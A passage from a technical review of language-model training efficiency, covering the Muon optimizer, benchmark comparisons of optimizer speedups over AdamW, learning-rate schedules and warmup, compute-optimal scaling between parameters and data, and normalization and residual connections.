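Many versions feed β · M_t + G_t into the second step, which gives the newest gradient extra weight (Nesterov momentum). Muon stores one matrix for each weight matrix, while AdamW stores two. Muon trains only the matrices inside the transformer blocks, and AdamW still trains the token vectors, the output layer and the normalization parameters.

The factor s puts these two kinds of update on the same scale. A typical entry of O_t has size 1/√n, where n is the larger dimension of the matrix, while a typical entry of an AdamW update is about 0.2. Researchers at Moonshot AI, a Chinese laboratory, therefore set s to 0.2√n, which lets Muon and AdamW share a learning rate. Zhao (2026) reports in *Towards a Principled Muon under μP* that the original Muon did poorly on large language models and that the Moonshot team traced the problem to this mismatch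 in update size.

### What the Newton–Schulz iteration computes

An exact singular value decomposition is slow on graphics processors. The Newton–Schulz iteration approximates UVᵀ using only matrix multiplication, which these processors do very fast. It first divides M by the square root of the sum of its squared entries, so that no singular value exceeds 1. It then repeats the following update, usually five times:

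X ← aX + (bA + cA²)X, where A = XXᵀ

Jordan's coefficients are a = 3.4445, b = −4.7750 and c = 2.0315. Since XXᵀX equals UΣ³Vᵀ, each round leaves the directions U and V unchanged and replaces every singular value σ with aσ + bσ³ + cσ⁵. After five rounds, a singular value of 0.5 ends at about 0.77 and one of 0.01 at about 0.70, which reduces the ratio between them from 50 to about 1.1.

These coefficients bring the singular values close to 1 quickly, but they don't converge to exactly 1. The approximation seems to do little harm. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2026) compared Muon with a version that computes UVᵀ exactly, and the exact version had only a slightly lower loss.

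For an m-by-n matrix with m no larger than n, one round takes about 4m²n + 2m³ FLOPs, so five rounds on a square matrix take 30m³. The forward and backward passes use 6m² FLOPs per token on the same matrix. For a batch of B tokens, the relative overhead is therefore 30m³ / (6m²B) = 5m/B. At a width of m = 4,096, the overhead is 16 percent for a batch of 131,000 tokens, 2 percent for a million, and less than 0.1 percent for 25 million.

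Measured times can be higher than FLOP counts suggest. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) reports that Muon's steps took 1.0 to 1.2 times as long as Adam's when updating all the weights of a small image-and-text model on one processor. AdamW has a further advantage on large clusters. It treats each matrix entry independently, so developers can split its arithmetic between chips at any point. Muon and SOAP need whole matrices, which means chips have to exchange more data. Khona and colleagues addressed this by assigning complete layers to each chip and sending the updated weights during the next forward pass.

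### Claims of twofold savings

Wen and colleagues list ten new optimizers with their claimed speedups over AdamW. Eight of the claims are 2×, including those for Sophia and MARS. Sophia estimates how sharply the loss curves for each parameter and takes smaller steps where it curves more sharply. MARS adds to each gradient a multiple of its change since the previous step, which cancels some of the noise. The claimed speedup for SOAP was 1.4×.

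Researchers at Moonshot AI reported the 2× figure for Muon on models with 400 million to 1.5 billion parameters. According to *MuonAll* (2025), which extends the optimizer to all parameters, they added weight decay and adjusted the size of the updates. They then used Muon to train Moonlight, a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active for each token, on 5.7 trillion tokens.

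Many of the 2× claims used the same weak baseline, the GPT-3 recipe. Leaving its learning rate untuned was enough to make training need up to 2× as much compute. At least seven papers used this recipe, with a peak learning rate of 0.0006. When Wen and colleagues fully tuned AdamW on a 130-million-parameter model, the best learning rate was 0.008, about 13 times as high.

Sophia's developers tuned AdamW's learning rate, but their program did not fully shuffle the training text. According to Wen and colleagues, this made the best learning rate for AdamW much lower than on shuffled text. With proper shuffling, Sophia gave no significant speedup on models below 0.5 billion parameters. SOAP's developers were among the few who tuned the baseline separately, and their claimed 1.4× speedup was the closest to what Wen and colleagues measured.

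### A comparison with every optimizer tuned

Wen and colleagues (ICLR 2026) compared eleven optimizers, including AdamW. They trained Llama-style transformers with 130 million, 300 million, 520 million and 1.2 billion parameters on one to eight times the Chinchilla-optimal number of tokens.

They tuned each optimizer by coordinate descent. They started from settings close to those in the optimizer's original paper and tried a grid of values for one hyperparameter while holding the rest fixed. They kept a new value if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003, moved to the next hyperparameter, and repeated the cycle until nothing improved. In one AdamW example, lengthening the warmup and halving the batch size lowered the loss from 3.298 to 3.263. By the rough conversion for small differences in loss, that is worth about a quarter of the compute, even though the starting settings were sensible.

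The researchers could fully tune the hyperparameters in only six settings. For six more, they re-tuned only the hyperparameters whose best values changed with model size or data. They then fit formulas to predict good values at 1.2 billion parameters. For AdamW, they checked the prediction with a full search at that size, and the predicted values gave a loss within 0.003 of the best they found.

No optimizer reached a 2× speedup over AdamW. The scalar methods averaged less than 1.2×, while the matrix methods gave about 1.3× on models up to 520 million parameters, with a maximum of 1.4×. AlgoPerf, an optimizer competition that covers several kinds of task, had also found that matrix methods and Nesterov momentum beat AdamW.

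The best optimizer depended on the amount of training data. Muon led at one to four times the Chinchilla-optimal amount, but SOAP and another matrix method, Kron, overtook it at eight times. Wen and colleagues suggest that long runs benefit more from keeping an average of squared gradients, which SOAP and Kron do in some form and Muon does not. This matters because developers often train small models far past the Chinchilla-optimal point, since small models are cheaper to run.

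At 1.2 billion parameters, the advantage of Muon and SOAP had fallen to 1.1×, and AdamW with Nesterov momentum, which needs no matrix calculations, did about as well. The gain also no longer appeared on benchmarks, where AdamW averaged 67.15 percent over ten tests and Muon averaged 66.98 percent.

Wen and colleagues also fitted separate scaling laws to AdamW and Muon. For a model with 7 billion parameters trained on 140 billion tokens, these laws predict a slightly worse loss for Muon (2.573) than for AdamW (2.571). This difference is smaller than the typical error of either fit on the models they trained (0.003 and 0.005), so it does not reliably show which optimizer would do better.

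### Carrying settings from small models to large ones

Tuning the largest models directly would take too much compute. Essential AI's *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) gives the example of a model with 3.7 billion parameters that took 100 hours to train on 128 chips. Testing every combination of eight learning rates and eight weight decays at that size would take about 820,000 chip-hours. Researchers therefore tune a small model and carry its settings over to the large one, a practice called hyperparameter transfer.

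The best-known rules for this are the maximal update parameterization (μP), which Greg Yang and Edward Hu introduced in 2021. It requires that one training step change the output of every layer by about the same amount per entry, however wide the layer is. This requirement determines how the learning rate should depend on the layer's input width d_in and output width d_out.

Each Adam step changes every entry of a weight matrix by about the learning rate, η. Each output sums contributions from d_in inputs, and these mostly reinforce each other because the update aligns with patterns in the inputs. The output therefore changes by about η · d_in, so η must fall as 1/d_in to keep that change constant.

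Muon needs a different rule for scaling the learning rate with width. The singular values of its plain update UVᵀ, without the factor s, are all about 1, so before the learning rate is applied, the update roughly preserves the length of the vectors it acts on. An input with d_in entries of size about 1 has length √d_in, and a change of the same size in each of d_out outputs has length √d_out. The learning rate should therefore be proportional to √(d_out/d_in), which stays constant when both widths grow together. Using Adam's rule with Muon makes the steps too small in wide models.

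Qiu and colleagues also derived such rules for Shampoo and SOAP, and tested them on transformers with widths from 128 to 4,096. The theory assumes extremely wide layers, and at realistic widths the best learning rates for SOAP and some forms of Shampoo still changed with width. Splitting the matrices into fixed-size blocks largely solved this, as did rescaling each update so that its largest singular value matched a set value. They also found that weight decay should shrink in proportion to 1/width for all the optimizers they tested.

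They then repeated much of the comparison by Wen and colleagues, using the same widths and depths. They tuned each optimizer thoroughly on the smallest model, with 190 million parameters, and used their scaling rules to set the hyperparameters for the larger models. The steady 1.4× gain for Muon, SOAP and Shampoo depended on these rules. When the researchers instead scaled Muon's learning rate and weight decay by the rule that suits AdamW, its gain at the largest size fell below 1.1×. At that size, doubling or halving the learning rate or weight decay set by their own rules did not improve any optimizer's results.

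The shrinking gain that Wen and colleagues found may therefore come from poor settings for Muon. They treated only Muon's learning rate as sensitive to scale, so they had no rule for lowering its weight decay in larger models. At 1.2 billion parameters, they ran a full search of settings for AdamW but not for Muon.

Qiu and colleagues also used different text and smaller batches than the other study, and trained only at about 20 tokens per parameter, so they did not test the long runs in which Muon fell behind SOAP. Their FLOP count excludes the optimizer's own computation, which by the formula above adds about 5 percent for Muon at their largest model size and batch of 131,000 tokens. Including it would reduce 1.4× to about 1.33×.

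### The effect of batch size

Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025), in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, trained 2,900 models with up to 720 million parameters and found a different ranking. At the largest size, MARS and AdEMAMix performed best, both well ahead of Muon. AdEMAMix is a version of AdamW that adds a second, slower average of past gradients. SOAP beat AdamW in short runs but fell behind it in the longest run at 720 million parameters.

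Wen and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to batch size. The most thoroughly tuned runs by Semenov and colleagues used batches of about 16,000 and 131,000 tokens, while Wen and colleagues used batches of at least 400,000. Small batches give noisy gradients, which should favour methods that average out noise, such as MARS and AdEMAMix.

This explanation doesn't fit all the evidence. In the experiments by Semenov and colleagues, MARS did poorly with the smallest batches and improved as the batches grew. MARS and AdEMAMix also led by the widest margin at 720 million parameters, with batches of a million tokens.

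For those larger runs, Wen and colleagues offer a more convincing explanation, the learning rate. Their best values at 520 million parameters were 0.004 to 0.008, whereas Semenov and colleagues used 0.001 to 0.002 and carried some settings over from smaller models. When Semenov and colleagues tested learning rates on a smaller model, SOAP and Muon did best at 0.002, the highest value tested, so their true optimum may have been higher.

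Semenov and colleagues also tested Muon with and without weight decay on the matrices it updates. The original version, which had none, did much worse, and the gap widened as the models grew. Some unfavourable results for Muon may be due to this omission.

Essential AI studied the effect of batch size more directly by training 500-million-parameter models with 13 batch sizes, from 128,000 to 16 million tokens, and recording the compute and time each run needed to reach the same loss. Larger batches shorten training by letting more chips work in parallel, but above a threshold called the critical batch size, the model needs more tokens in total. For any given training time, Muon needed less compute than AdamW.

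In a further test with a billion-parameter model, Essential AI found that the ratio of tokens AdamW needed to tokens Muon needed stayed constant or rose as batches grew, even at very large batch sizes. *Muon* (2025), a study of the optimizer in mixture-of-experts models, summarizes the Essential AI result as 10 to 15 percent fewer tokens, or a gain of 1.11× to 1.18×. A developer who wants to finish quickly may gain more, because Muon makes it practical to use larger batches.

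### Scaling laws for optimizers

Volkova, Safaryan and colleagues (2026) showed in *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* that separate fits for each optimizer, like those behind the 7-billion-parameter prediction, are unreliable. When they refitted AdamW's curve repeatedly, leaving out one training run each time, its coefficient for model size averaged 4,966 with a standard deviation of 4,612. Very different sets of constants matched the measured losses about equally well, so the constants are of little use for predicting which optimizer would do better at a larger scale.

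They proposed one formula for all optimizers:

L = A/(ρ_N · N)^α + B/(ρ_D · D)^β + E

The formula uses AdamW's values of A, B, E and the exponents for every optimizer. Each other optimizer has only two parameters of its own, ρ_N, which scales the effective model size, and ρ_D, which scales the effective amount of data. Since training compute is proportional to N times D, the compute-equivalent gain under this formula is the product of ρ_N and ρ_D.

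Volkova and colleagues trained models of 50 million to 1.5 billion parameters on 30 to 200 tokens per parameter. They used two designs, one based on Llama and one on OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The table lists their factors, converted to compute-equivalent gains, beside the earlier estimates.

| Study | Largest model | Batch, in tokens | Muon | SOAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
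| Wen and colleagues | 1.2 billion | at least 400,000 | 1.1× | 1.1× |
| Qiu and colleagues | 1.4 billion | 131,000 | 1.4× | 1.4× |
| Volkova and colleagues, Llama | 1.5 billion | 524,000 | 1.4× | 1.7× |
| Volkova and colleagues, OLMo | 1.5 billion | 524,000 | 2.0× | 2.4× |

The gains are much larger on the OLMo models than on the Llama models, so an optimizer's multiplier may not carry over from one training recipe to another, even at the same model size. The two sets of models differ in both architecture and training text, and the experiment does not separate the effects of the two.

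The shared formula predicted the losses of the 1.5-billion-parameter models with less than half the error of separate fits. However, it assumes that an optimizer's gain is the same at every scale, so it cannot show whether the gain shrinks with scale. The assumption fits imperfectly, since on the OLMo models the error for the other optimizers was about 20 times the error for AdamW.

Volkova and colleagues also refitted the OLMo results using wall-clock time instead of tokens. SOAP's time factor was 1.44 and Muon's was only 1.01, although Muon's model-size factor rose to 1.22. These figures depend heavily on the software and hardware, but they suggest that slower steps offset much of the token savings.

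### Muon in large training runs

Several Chinese laboratories have nevertheless adopted Muon for their main models. Moonshot AI used a variant called MuonClip to train Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists Zhipu AI's GLM-4.5 and GLM-5 and DeepSeek's DeepSeek-V4 as other models pretrained with Muon. These runs show that the optimizer works at very large scale. They are weaker evidence of how much compute it saves, because measuring the savings would require training a comparable model with AdamW.

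Khona and colleagues made such comparisons on mixture-of-experts models, using up to 5 × 10^22 FLOPs, about 200 times the compute of the largest run by Qiu and colleagues. Their biggest model had 72 billion parameters, with 8 billion active per token, and they trained it on a trillion tokens. Muon reached a lower loss than AdamW with batches of 50 million tokens, twice the size of AdamW's. The model trained with Muon averaged 63.5 percent on coding, against 59.0 for the one trained with AdamW, but it did worse on mathematics, averaging 80.8 percent against 84.0.

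The team did not convert the difference in loss into a compute multiplier. They also matched the typical size of the updates, as Moonshot AI had done, rather than tuning the learning rate separately for each optimizer. Qiu and colleagues argue that this matching rule scales incorrectly with width. The result is still strong evidence that Muon keeps its advantage at this scale, but it does not show whether the gain is closer to 1.1× or 1.4×.

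SOAP had to be modified before it could run at this scale. To save time, the standard version recalculates its eigenvectors only about every ten steps, and it does so without the newest gradient. With very large batches, the eigenvectors became outdated early in training, which made the loss jump. A model with 621 million parameters recovered from these jumps, but one with 8 billion did not. Khona and colleagues fixed the problem by recalculating the eigenvectors at every step with the current gradient, and they improved stability further by estimating L and R differently. On a model with 30 billion parameters, the modified SOAP reached a slightly lower loss than Muon but used considerably more memory.

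## Learning-rate schedules, warmup and training length

Changing the learning rate during a run takes no extra computation, yet it can affect the final loss as much as the choice of optimizer. Nearly every language-model recipe raises the rate from zero over the first steps (warmup) and lowers it later (decay). Using some form of decay reduces the compute needed by a factor of two or more compared with a constant rate. Estimates of the gain from choosing one form of decay over another range from under 5 percent to 2.5×, and much of that spread comes from differences in how long the models were trained. How to divide compute between a longer run and a larger model is a separate choice, and the gain from making it well grows with scale.

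### The common schedules

In these formulas, η_max is the peak learning rate, W is the number of warmup steps, T is the total number of steps, and K is the length of a final decay phase.

- Linear warmup: η_t = η_max · t/W, up to step W
- Inverse square-root decay: η_t = η_max · √(W/t)
- Cosine decay: η_t = η_min + ½(η_max − η_min) · (1 + cos(π(t − W)/(T − W)))
- Linear decay to zero: η_t = η_max · (T − t)/(T − W)
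- Warmup-stable-decay (WSD): η_t = η_max up to step T − K, then η_max · (T − t)/K

The original transformer used inverse square-root decay. GPT-3, Chinchilla and the first two Llama models used cosine decay to 10 percent of the peak learning rate, according to *Straight to Zero* (Bergsma, Dey and colleagues, 2025). Cosine and linear decay require developers to fix the length of the run in advance, while warmup-stable-decay (WSD) lets them decide later. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) reports that large projects have adopted WSD and often keep the learning rate constant for weeks or months.

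### Why the rate starts low

Topollai and Choromanska (2026), in *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains*, explain warmup with a simple model in which the loss is a bowl, steeper in some directions than in others. In a direction with curvature h, each step at learning rate η multiplies the remaining error by 1 − ηh. If ηh is above 2, the error grows at every step and training diverges. If ηh is just below 2, each step overshoots the minimum and lands almost as far away on the other side. At ηh = 1.98, for example, the loss in that direction falls by only 4 percent per step. Warmup takes the learning rate through lower values that remove this error much faster (at ηh = 1, a single step removes all of it). However, it also slows progress in the flat directions, which need a high rate. The best warmup length increases with the peak rate.

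The tests used Llama-style models with 60 million to 350 million parameters. The shortest warmup that prevented failure grew with the peak learning rate and the model size, and was longer for small batches. The warmup that gave the lowest loss was often far longer. In the best runs it took 23 to 39 percent of 128,000 steps, whereas *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives 1 to 5 percent as typical. These runs kept the learning rate constant after warmup, but adding a decay phase largely preserved the ranking.

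Averaged over all the peak rates, the final loss was 0.014 above the best tested with a fixed warmup of 1,000 steps, and 0.013 above it with a warmup of 10 percent. At these models' losses, either gap corresponds to roughly a tenth of the compute. The gap would probably be smaller for developers who also tune the peak rate, because a short warmup works well at lower rates.

Other researchers have attributed the need for warmup to Adam's running averages, which are based on few gradients at first, and to curvature that changes early in training. The position of the normalization layers also affects how much warmup a transformer needs. *Where Does Warm-Up Come From?* (2026) derives a full learning-rate schedule for a family of optimizers that includes Muon. It assumes that the curvature depends on how far the loss is above its minimum. The schedule that follows from its convergence proof rises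 and then falls.

### Why it ends low

A standard result for SGD on a bowl-shaped loss shows why the rate should fall. With a constant learning rate, the gap between the current loss and the minimum after t steps is at most

(1 − ημ)^t · R² + ησ²,

where R is the starting distance from the minimum, μ measures curvature and σ² is the noise in the gradients. The starting error shrinks with every step, and shrinks faster at a high rate. The noise term doesn't shrink with time at all, only with η. A high rate is therefore best early in training and a low rate late.

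Bergsma and colleagues describe the same effect in AdamW. The model's weights are effectively a weighted average of past updates over about 1/(ηλ) steps, where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay. At a learning rate of 0.002 and a weight decay of 0.1, that is 5,000 steps. Lowering the learning rate spreads the average over more updates, which cancels more of the noise.

Another common picture, described in *ScheduleFree+* (Defazio, 2026), is a river valley. At a constant learning rate, the parameters bounce between the steep walls while also moving along the river, and this progress shows in the loss only when the rate falls and the bouncing stops. *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (Hägele, Bakouch and colleagues, 2024) supports this picture with the finding that the loss fell smoothly along a straight line from the weights before the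 decay phase to the weights after it. *The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling* (Schaipp, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) showed that theory for simple bowl-shaped losses also predicts the sudden drop in loss as the rate falls.

Bergsma and colleagues compared learning-rate schedules on a model with 610 million parameters, trained on 20 tokens per parameter, and tried six peak rates for each schedule. The table converts each schedule's best loss to compute, first using the exponent and loss floor from the Chinchilla study (0.154 and 1.69), then those from Gundlach and colleagues (0.093 and 1.9). The multipliers are rough because the true floor for this text is unknown.

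| Schedule | Best loss | Compute relative to linear decay to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 2.711 | 2.6× to 7.7× |
| Inverse square root | 2.665 | 1.9× to 4.1× |
| Linear to 10% of peak | 2.591 | 1.16× to 1.37× |
| Cosine to 10% of peak | 2.590 | 1.15× to 1.35× |
| Cosine to zero | 2.574 | 1.02× to 1.05× |
| Linear to zero | 2.571 | 1× |

### Why the measured gains disagree

Gundlach and colleagues found differences of less than 5 percent between inverse square-root, linear and cosine decay in their small single-component tests, which used 20 tokens per parameter. The table also shows a difference of no more than 5 percent between linear and cosine decay when they end at the same rate, but it shows a larger difference for inverse square-root decay. One likely reason for this discrepancy is the high target loss of 5.3 in those tests. If a run reaches that loss before it finishes, the test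 leaves out the last part of the decay and can miss much of the schedule's effect.

Changing the final learning rate saves more compute than changing the shape of the curve, and the savings depend on the length of the run. At 2 tokens per parameter, models with 111 million parameters did worse when the rate decayed to zero than when it decayed to 10 percent of its peak. At 20 tokens per parameter, decay to zero did better, and at 200 its best run had a 1.6 percent lower loss. In the bound above, a longer run makes the starting error negligible and leaves only the noise to reduce. Larger batches have less noise, so they should reduce the benefit of decay to zero.

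A model with 610 million parameters reached a lower loss after 80 tokens per parameter with decay to zero than after 200 with decay to 10 percent, a compute saving of 60 percent, or 2.5×. However, both runs used the same peak learning rate, which Bergsma and colleagues had carried over from a small model tuned for decay to 10 percent on much shorter runs. Long runs that stop at 10 percent need a lower peak, so this choice put the baseline at a disadvantage. On the 111-million-parameter model, tuning the peak separately for each schedule cut the advantage of decay to zero at 200 tokens per parameter from 2.8 to 1.6 percent. If tuning had the same effect on the larger model, the saving would be nearer 1.7×.

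Earlier experiments could easily miss the gain from decaying the learning rate to zero. The Chinchilla team reported slightly better results with decay to 10 percent of the peak rate. Researchers often compare schedules on short runs, where decay to zero does badly, or at a single peak rate that suits the old schedule. In one codebase, Bergsma and colleagues also got better results from decay to 10 percent at first, and raising the peak rate made training diverge. Decay to zero did better only after they switched from 16-bit to 32-bit arithmetic.

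Later results mostly fit this account. Defazio tuned the peak rate for each schedule and found that a cosine schedule ending at 10 percent of the peak did worse than the other endings tested, which barely differed from one another. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compares cosine, linear and WSD schedules that all end at 10 percent, using a 100-million-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens. It finds essentially the same final loss for all three.

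A lower loss may not mean a better model, though. Hägele and colleagues trained a billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens and found that ending a cosine schedule at zero instead of 10 percent of the peak learning rate lowered its average benchmark score from 46.26 to 45.88. That difference is small, and Bergsma and colleagues found that their improvements in loss did come with better benchmark scores. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) argues for leaving out decay when the model will be trained further.

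### Reusing one long run

Hägele and colleagues showed in 2024 that the warmup-stable-decay (WSD) schedule could greatly reduce the compute needed for scaling experiments. A cosine schedule gives a fair result only at the end of its run, so researchers had been training a separate model from scratch for every training length. With WSD, they can train each model once at a constant learning rate, save copies along the way, and run a short decay from each copy. A linear decay over the last 20 percent of the steps matched a cosine schedule ending at 10 percent of its peak learning rate. Decaying along the curve 1 − √((t − T + K)/K), which drops faster at first, did slightly better. Here t is the current step, T is the total number of steps, and K is the number of decay steps.

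An estimate of the savings for the original Chinchilla experiments assumes runs of 10, 15, 20 and 25 tokens per parameter for each model size. Separate runs need 70 tokens per parameter in total. One run of 25, plus three extra decays that each last a tenth as long as the shorter run they replace, needs 29.5. This would cut the total compute by a factor of 2.4, from 5.59 × 10^23 to 2.36 × 10^23 FLOPs. The method reduces the compute needed for research, but not the compute needed to train any single model.

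For a single training run of known length, WSD seems slightly worse than linear decay to zero. Bergsma and colleagues measured a 0.84 percent gap in loss at 80 tokens per parameter, and Defazio consistently found the same ranking. Bergsma and colleagues also point out that the best constant rate falls as runs get longer, so developers who use WSD still need to know roughly how long they will train.

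Whether WSD beats cosine depends on the length of the decay. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) reports a lower loss for WSD than for cosine when the decay takes 20,000 of 100,000 steps, and finds that the length of the decay matters much more than its final rate. *IMU-1* (2026) reports the same loss as cosine for a 20 percent decay and a 3.5 percent higher loss for a 10 percent decay. The IMU-1 figures are less precise than they look, because all five losses in the comparison are multiples of 1/64, as they would be if the software had rounded them to a 16-bit format, and one rounding step is equivalent to more than a tenth of the compute. The 10 percent decay also did worse than no decay at all, which suggests that the results are quite noisy.

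Schedule-free methods replace decay with averaging. They keep two sets of weights, z and x, and repeat three operations:

1. y = (1 − β) · z + β · x
2. z ← z − γ · G(y)
3. x ← (1 − c) · x + c · z, with c = 1/(t + 1)

G(y) is the step an ordinary optimizer such as AdamW would take at the point y, γ is the learning rate, and β is about 0.9. The weights x, the running average of z, are the finished model and can be used at any point in training. The method still needs warmup.

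Hägele and colleagues found that an early version of the schedule-free optimizer did no better than a warmup-stable-decay (WSD) schedule and was sensitive to its momentum settings. It also fell behind with large batches until Defazio, who co-developed the method, restored ordinary momentum. For a 120-million-parameter model trained on 1,000 tokens per parameter, linear decay needed a run 1.45 times as long to match the new version's loss. The gain mostly disappeared on shorter runs. At 20 tokens per parameter, linear decay was slightly better for the larger models, which had up to 2 billion parameters.

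### Dividing compute between parameters and data

Training compute (C) is about six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, so a developer with a fixed amount of compute can train a large model briefly or a small one for longer. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI concluded that the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the best amount of data as C^0.27. With ten times the compute, this rule gives 5.4 times as many parameters but only 1.9 times as many tokens. In 2022 the Chinchilla study by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that both should grow as C^0.5, or about 3.2 times each for the same increase in compute.

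Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that Kaplan's team erred by not matching the learning-rate schedule to the length of each run. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) tested this by reproducing Kaplan's setup and correcting one thing at a time. It started from Kaplan's unadjusted exponent of 0.88, which his team had lowered to 0.73 to account for an unsuitable batch size.

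| Setup | Exponent for model size |
|---|---|
| Kaplan's setup, reproduced | 0.84 |
| Counting the compute of the output layer | 0.71 |
| Shortening the warmup for small models | 0.60 |
| Adding cosine decay matched to each run | 0.57 |
| Tuning batch size, learning rate and AdamW's β₂, without decay | 0.50 |

Warmup mattered because Kaplan's lasted 1.57 billion tokens for every model, which is about 16 times the Chinchilla-optimal amount of data for a model with 5 million parameters. Small models therefore needed far too many tokens to get past warmup, which made the best amount of data appear to grow slowly with compute. Decay hardly changed the exponent, but it lowered the loss, and by more as compute grew. The gain from decay may therefore depend on scale.

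Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attribute most of the discrepancy to Kaplan leaving the token vectors out of the parameter count, which matters in small models. They took the Chinchilla formula for the loss, counted parameters as Kaplan did over his range of model sizes, and got exponents of 0.74 to 0.78. They also trained models with up to 4.6 million parameters and got an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the token vectors. Porian and colleagues reply that this explains only the adjusted exponent of 0.73, and that the effect of the warmup error appears when the exponent to be explained is 0.88. Both studies agree that miscounting the parameters of small models was a major cause.

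### What the rebalancing saved

Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from switching rules by treating the Chinchilla formula as the truth. Kaplan's rule gives N = 3.6 × 10^−6 · C^0.73 parameters and D = 4.6 × 10^4 · C^0.27 tokens. The formula then gives a reducible loss of

r = 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28.

With the best division, reaching r takes only about 5.4 × 10^19 / r^6.5 FLOPs. Dividing C by this amount gives the multiplier:

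M(C) = 1.85 × 10^−20 · C · (28,738/C^0.2482 + 20.34/C^0.0756)^6.512

At 10^23 FLOPs, Kaplan's rule gives 222 billion parameters and 75 billion tokens. The parameter term of the loss is 0.056 and the data term is 0.371, so most of the reducible loss comes from too little data. The best split of compute between parameters and tokens reaches the same reducible loss, 0.427, with 1.4 × 10^22 FLOPs, or 7.3 times less compute.

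The formula's constants are uncertain. Researchers at Epoch AI refitted the formula to the Chinchilla data to correct errors in the original fit, and Pearce and Song list both sets of constants. The last column of the table repeats the calculation with the refitted constants.

| Compute (FLOPs) | Parameters under Kaplan's rule | Tokens under Kaplan's rule | Gain, original constants | Gain, refitted constants |
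|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^19 | 267 million | 6.2 billion | 1.0× | 1.0× |
| 10^20 | 1.4 billion | 12 billion | 1.2× | 1.1× |
| 1.3 × 10^22 | 50 billion | 43 billion | 3.7× | 2.4× |
| 10^23 | 222 billion | 75 billion | 7.3× | 3.9× |

The refitted figures are probably more accurate. At 10^23 FLOPs, the refitted formula gives an optimum of about 19 tokens per parameter, close to the usual Chinchilla ratio, while the original constants give 78. Gundlach and colleagues also offer a simpler power law for large budgets, 6.13 × 10^−12 · C^0.508, but it gives 3.0× at 10^23 FLOPs, less than half the value of the equation it is meant to approximate.

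All these gains are calculated as if developers had followed Kaplan's rule, but Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that for many models nobody knows whether they did. GPT-3, which OpenAI trained soon after publishing the rule, had 175 billion parameters and used about 300 billion tokens. For its budget of 3.15 × 10^23 FLOPs, the rule prescribes about 510 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens. With the original constants, rebalancing would have saved 11× if OpenAI had followed the rule, but only about 3× given the split it actually used. The 3.7× that Gundlach and colleagues credit to rebalancing by 2023 is therefore probably too high for any developer that, like OpenAI, used more data than the rule prescribed.

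## Normalization and residual connections

A single learning rate can suit every layer of a network only if the signals in those layers have similar sizes. Normalization and residual connections keep those sizes under control, and most large networks now use both. Measured compute savings from better normalization in a transformer range from about 1.1× to 1.9×, and newer residual designs save a further 1.25× to 1.8×, according to their developers. These multipliers leave out part of the benefit, because a network that fails to train without a component provides no baseline for measuring that component's savings.

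### Origins in image networks

Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy of Google introduced batch normalization in 2015. It rescales each feature x using the feature's mean μ and variance σ² over the current batch of examples:

y = γ · (x − μ)/√(σ² + ε) + β

The learned numbers γ and β let the network use a different scale or offset, and ε has the same purpose as in Adam. Ioffe and Szegedy tested the method on Google's Inception network, which needed 31 million training steps to classify 72.2 percent of a standard set of photographs correctly. With batch normalization alone, it needed 13.3 million, a saving of 2.3×. When they also raised the learning rate fivefold and made several other changes, such as removing dropout, it needed only 2.1 million. Their headline figure of 14 times fewer steps is for this last version, so much of the saving came from settings that normalization made usable.

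Later that year, Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft found that ordinary networks got worse as they got deeper. A 34-layer network had a higher error (28.5 percent) than an 18-layer one (27.9 percent). It also did worse on the training images, so overfitting was not the cause. They added residual connections, each of which adds the input x of a group of layers to the group's output F(x), giving x + F(x). The error of the 34-layer network fell to 25.0 percent.

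The improvement comes from how gradients travel backwards. If J_i is the matrix of derivatives of layer i, the gradient at layer j of a network with K layers is

∂loss/∂x_j = ∂loss/∂x_K · (I + J_(K−1)) ··· (I + J_j).

Multiplying out the brackets gives a sum in which one term is the identity matrix (I), so part of the gradient reaches the early layers unchanged, however deep the network is.

Kaiming He and colleagues reported compute savings per image rather than per training run. Their 34-layer residual network used 3.6 billion multiply-add operations per image, compared with 19.6 billion for VGG-19, a leading design from the previous year. It would be hard to define how much training compute residual connections alone save, because the 34-layer network without them never came close to the same error.

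### Layer normalization and RMSNorm

Batch normalization suits language models poorly, because it makes the result for one text depend on the other texts in the batch. Layer normalization, which Jimmy Ba, Jamie Kiros and Geoffrey Hinton published in 2016, instead calculates the mean and variance over the entries of a single token's vector. RMSNorm, which Biao Zhang and Rico Sennrich published in 2019, leaves out the mean:

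LayerNorm(x) = γ · (x − μ)/√(σ² + ε) + β

RMSNorm(x) = γ · x/√(mean(x²) + ε)

With γ = 1 and β = 0, layer normalization turns the vector (3, 1, 1, 3) into (1, −1, −1, 1), while RMSNorm turns it into about (1.34, 0.45, 0.45, 1.34). Zhang and Sennrich reported that the two gave similar quality and that RMSNorm reduced running time by 7 to 64 percent, depending on the model.

Gundlach and colleagues measured a gain of 1.09× from replacing layer normalization with RMSNorm in their 3.6-million-parameter transformer. The saved arithmetic is too small to explain this, because normalization takes only a few operations per entry, far fewer than the matrix multiplications. Either the model learned slightly faster or the difference came from tuning, because they tried widely spaced learning rates, each about 1.8 times the one before. RMSNorm more reliably makes the model run faster, which a FLOP count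 barely reflects.

### Where the normalization goes

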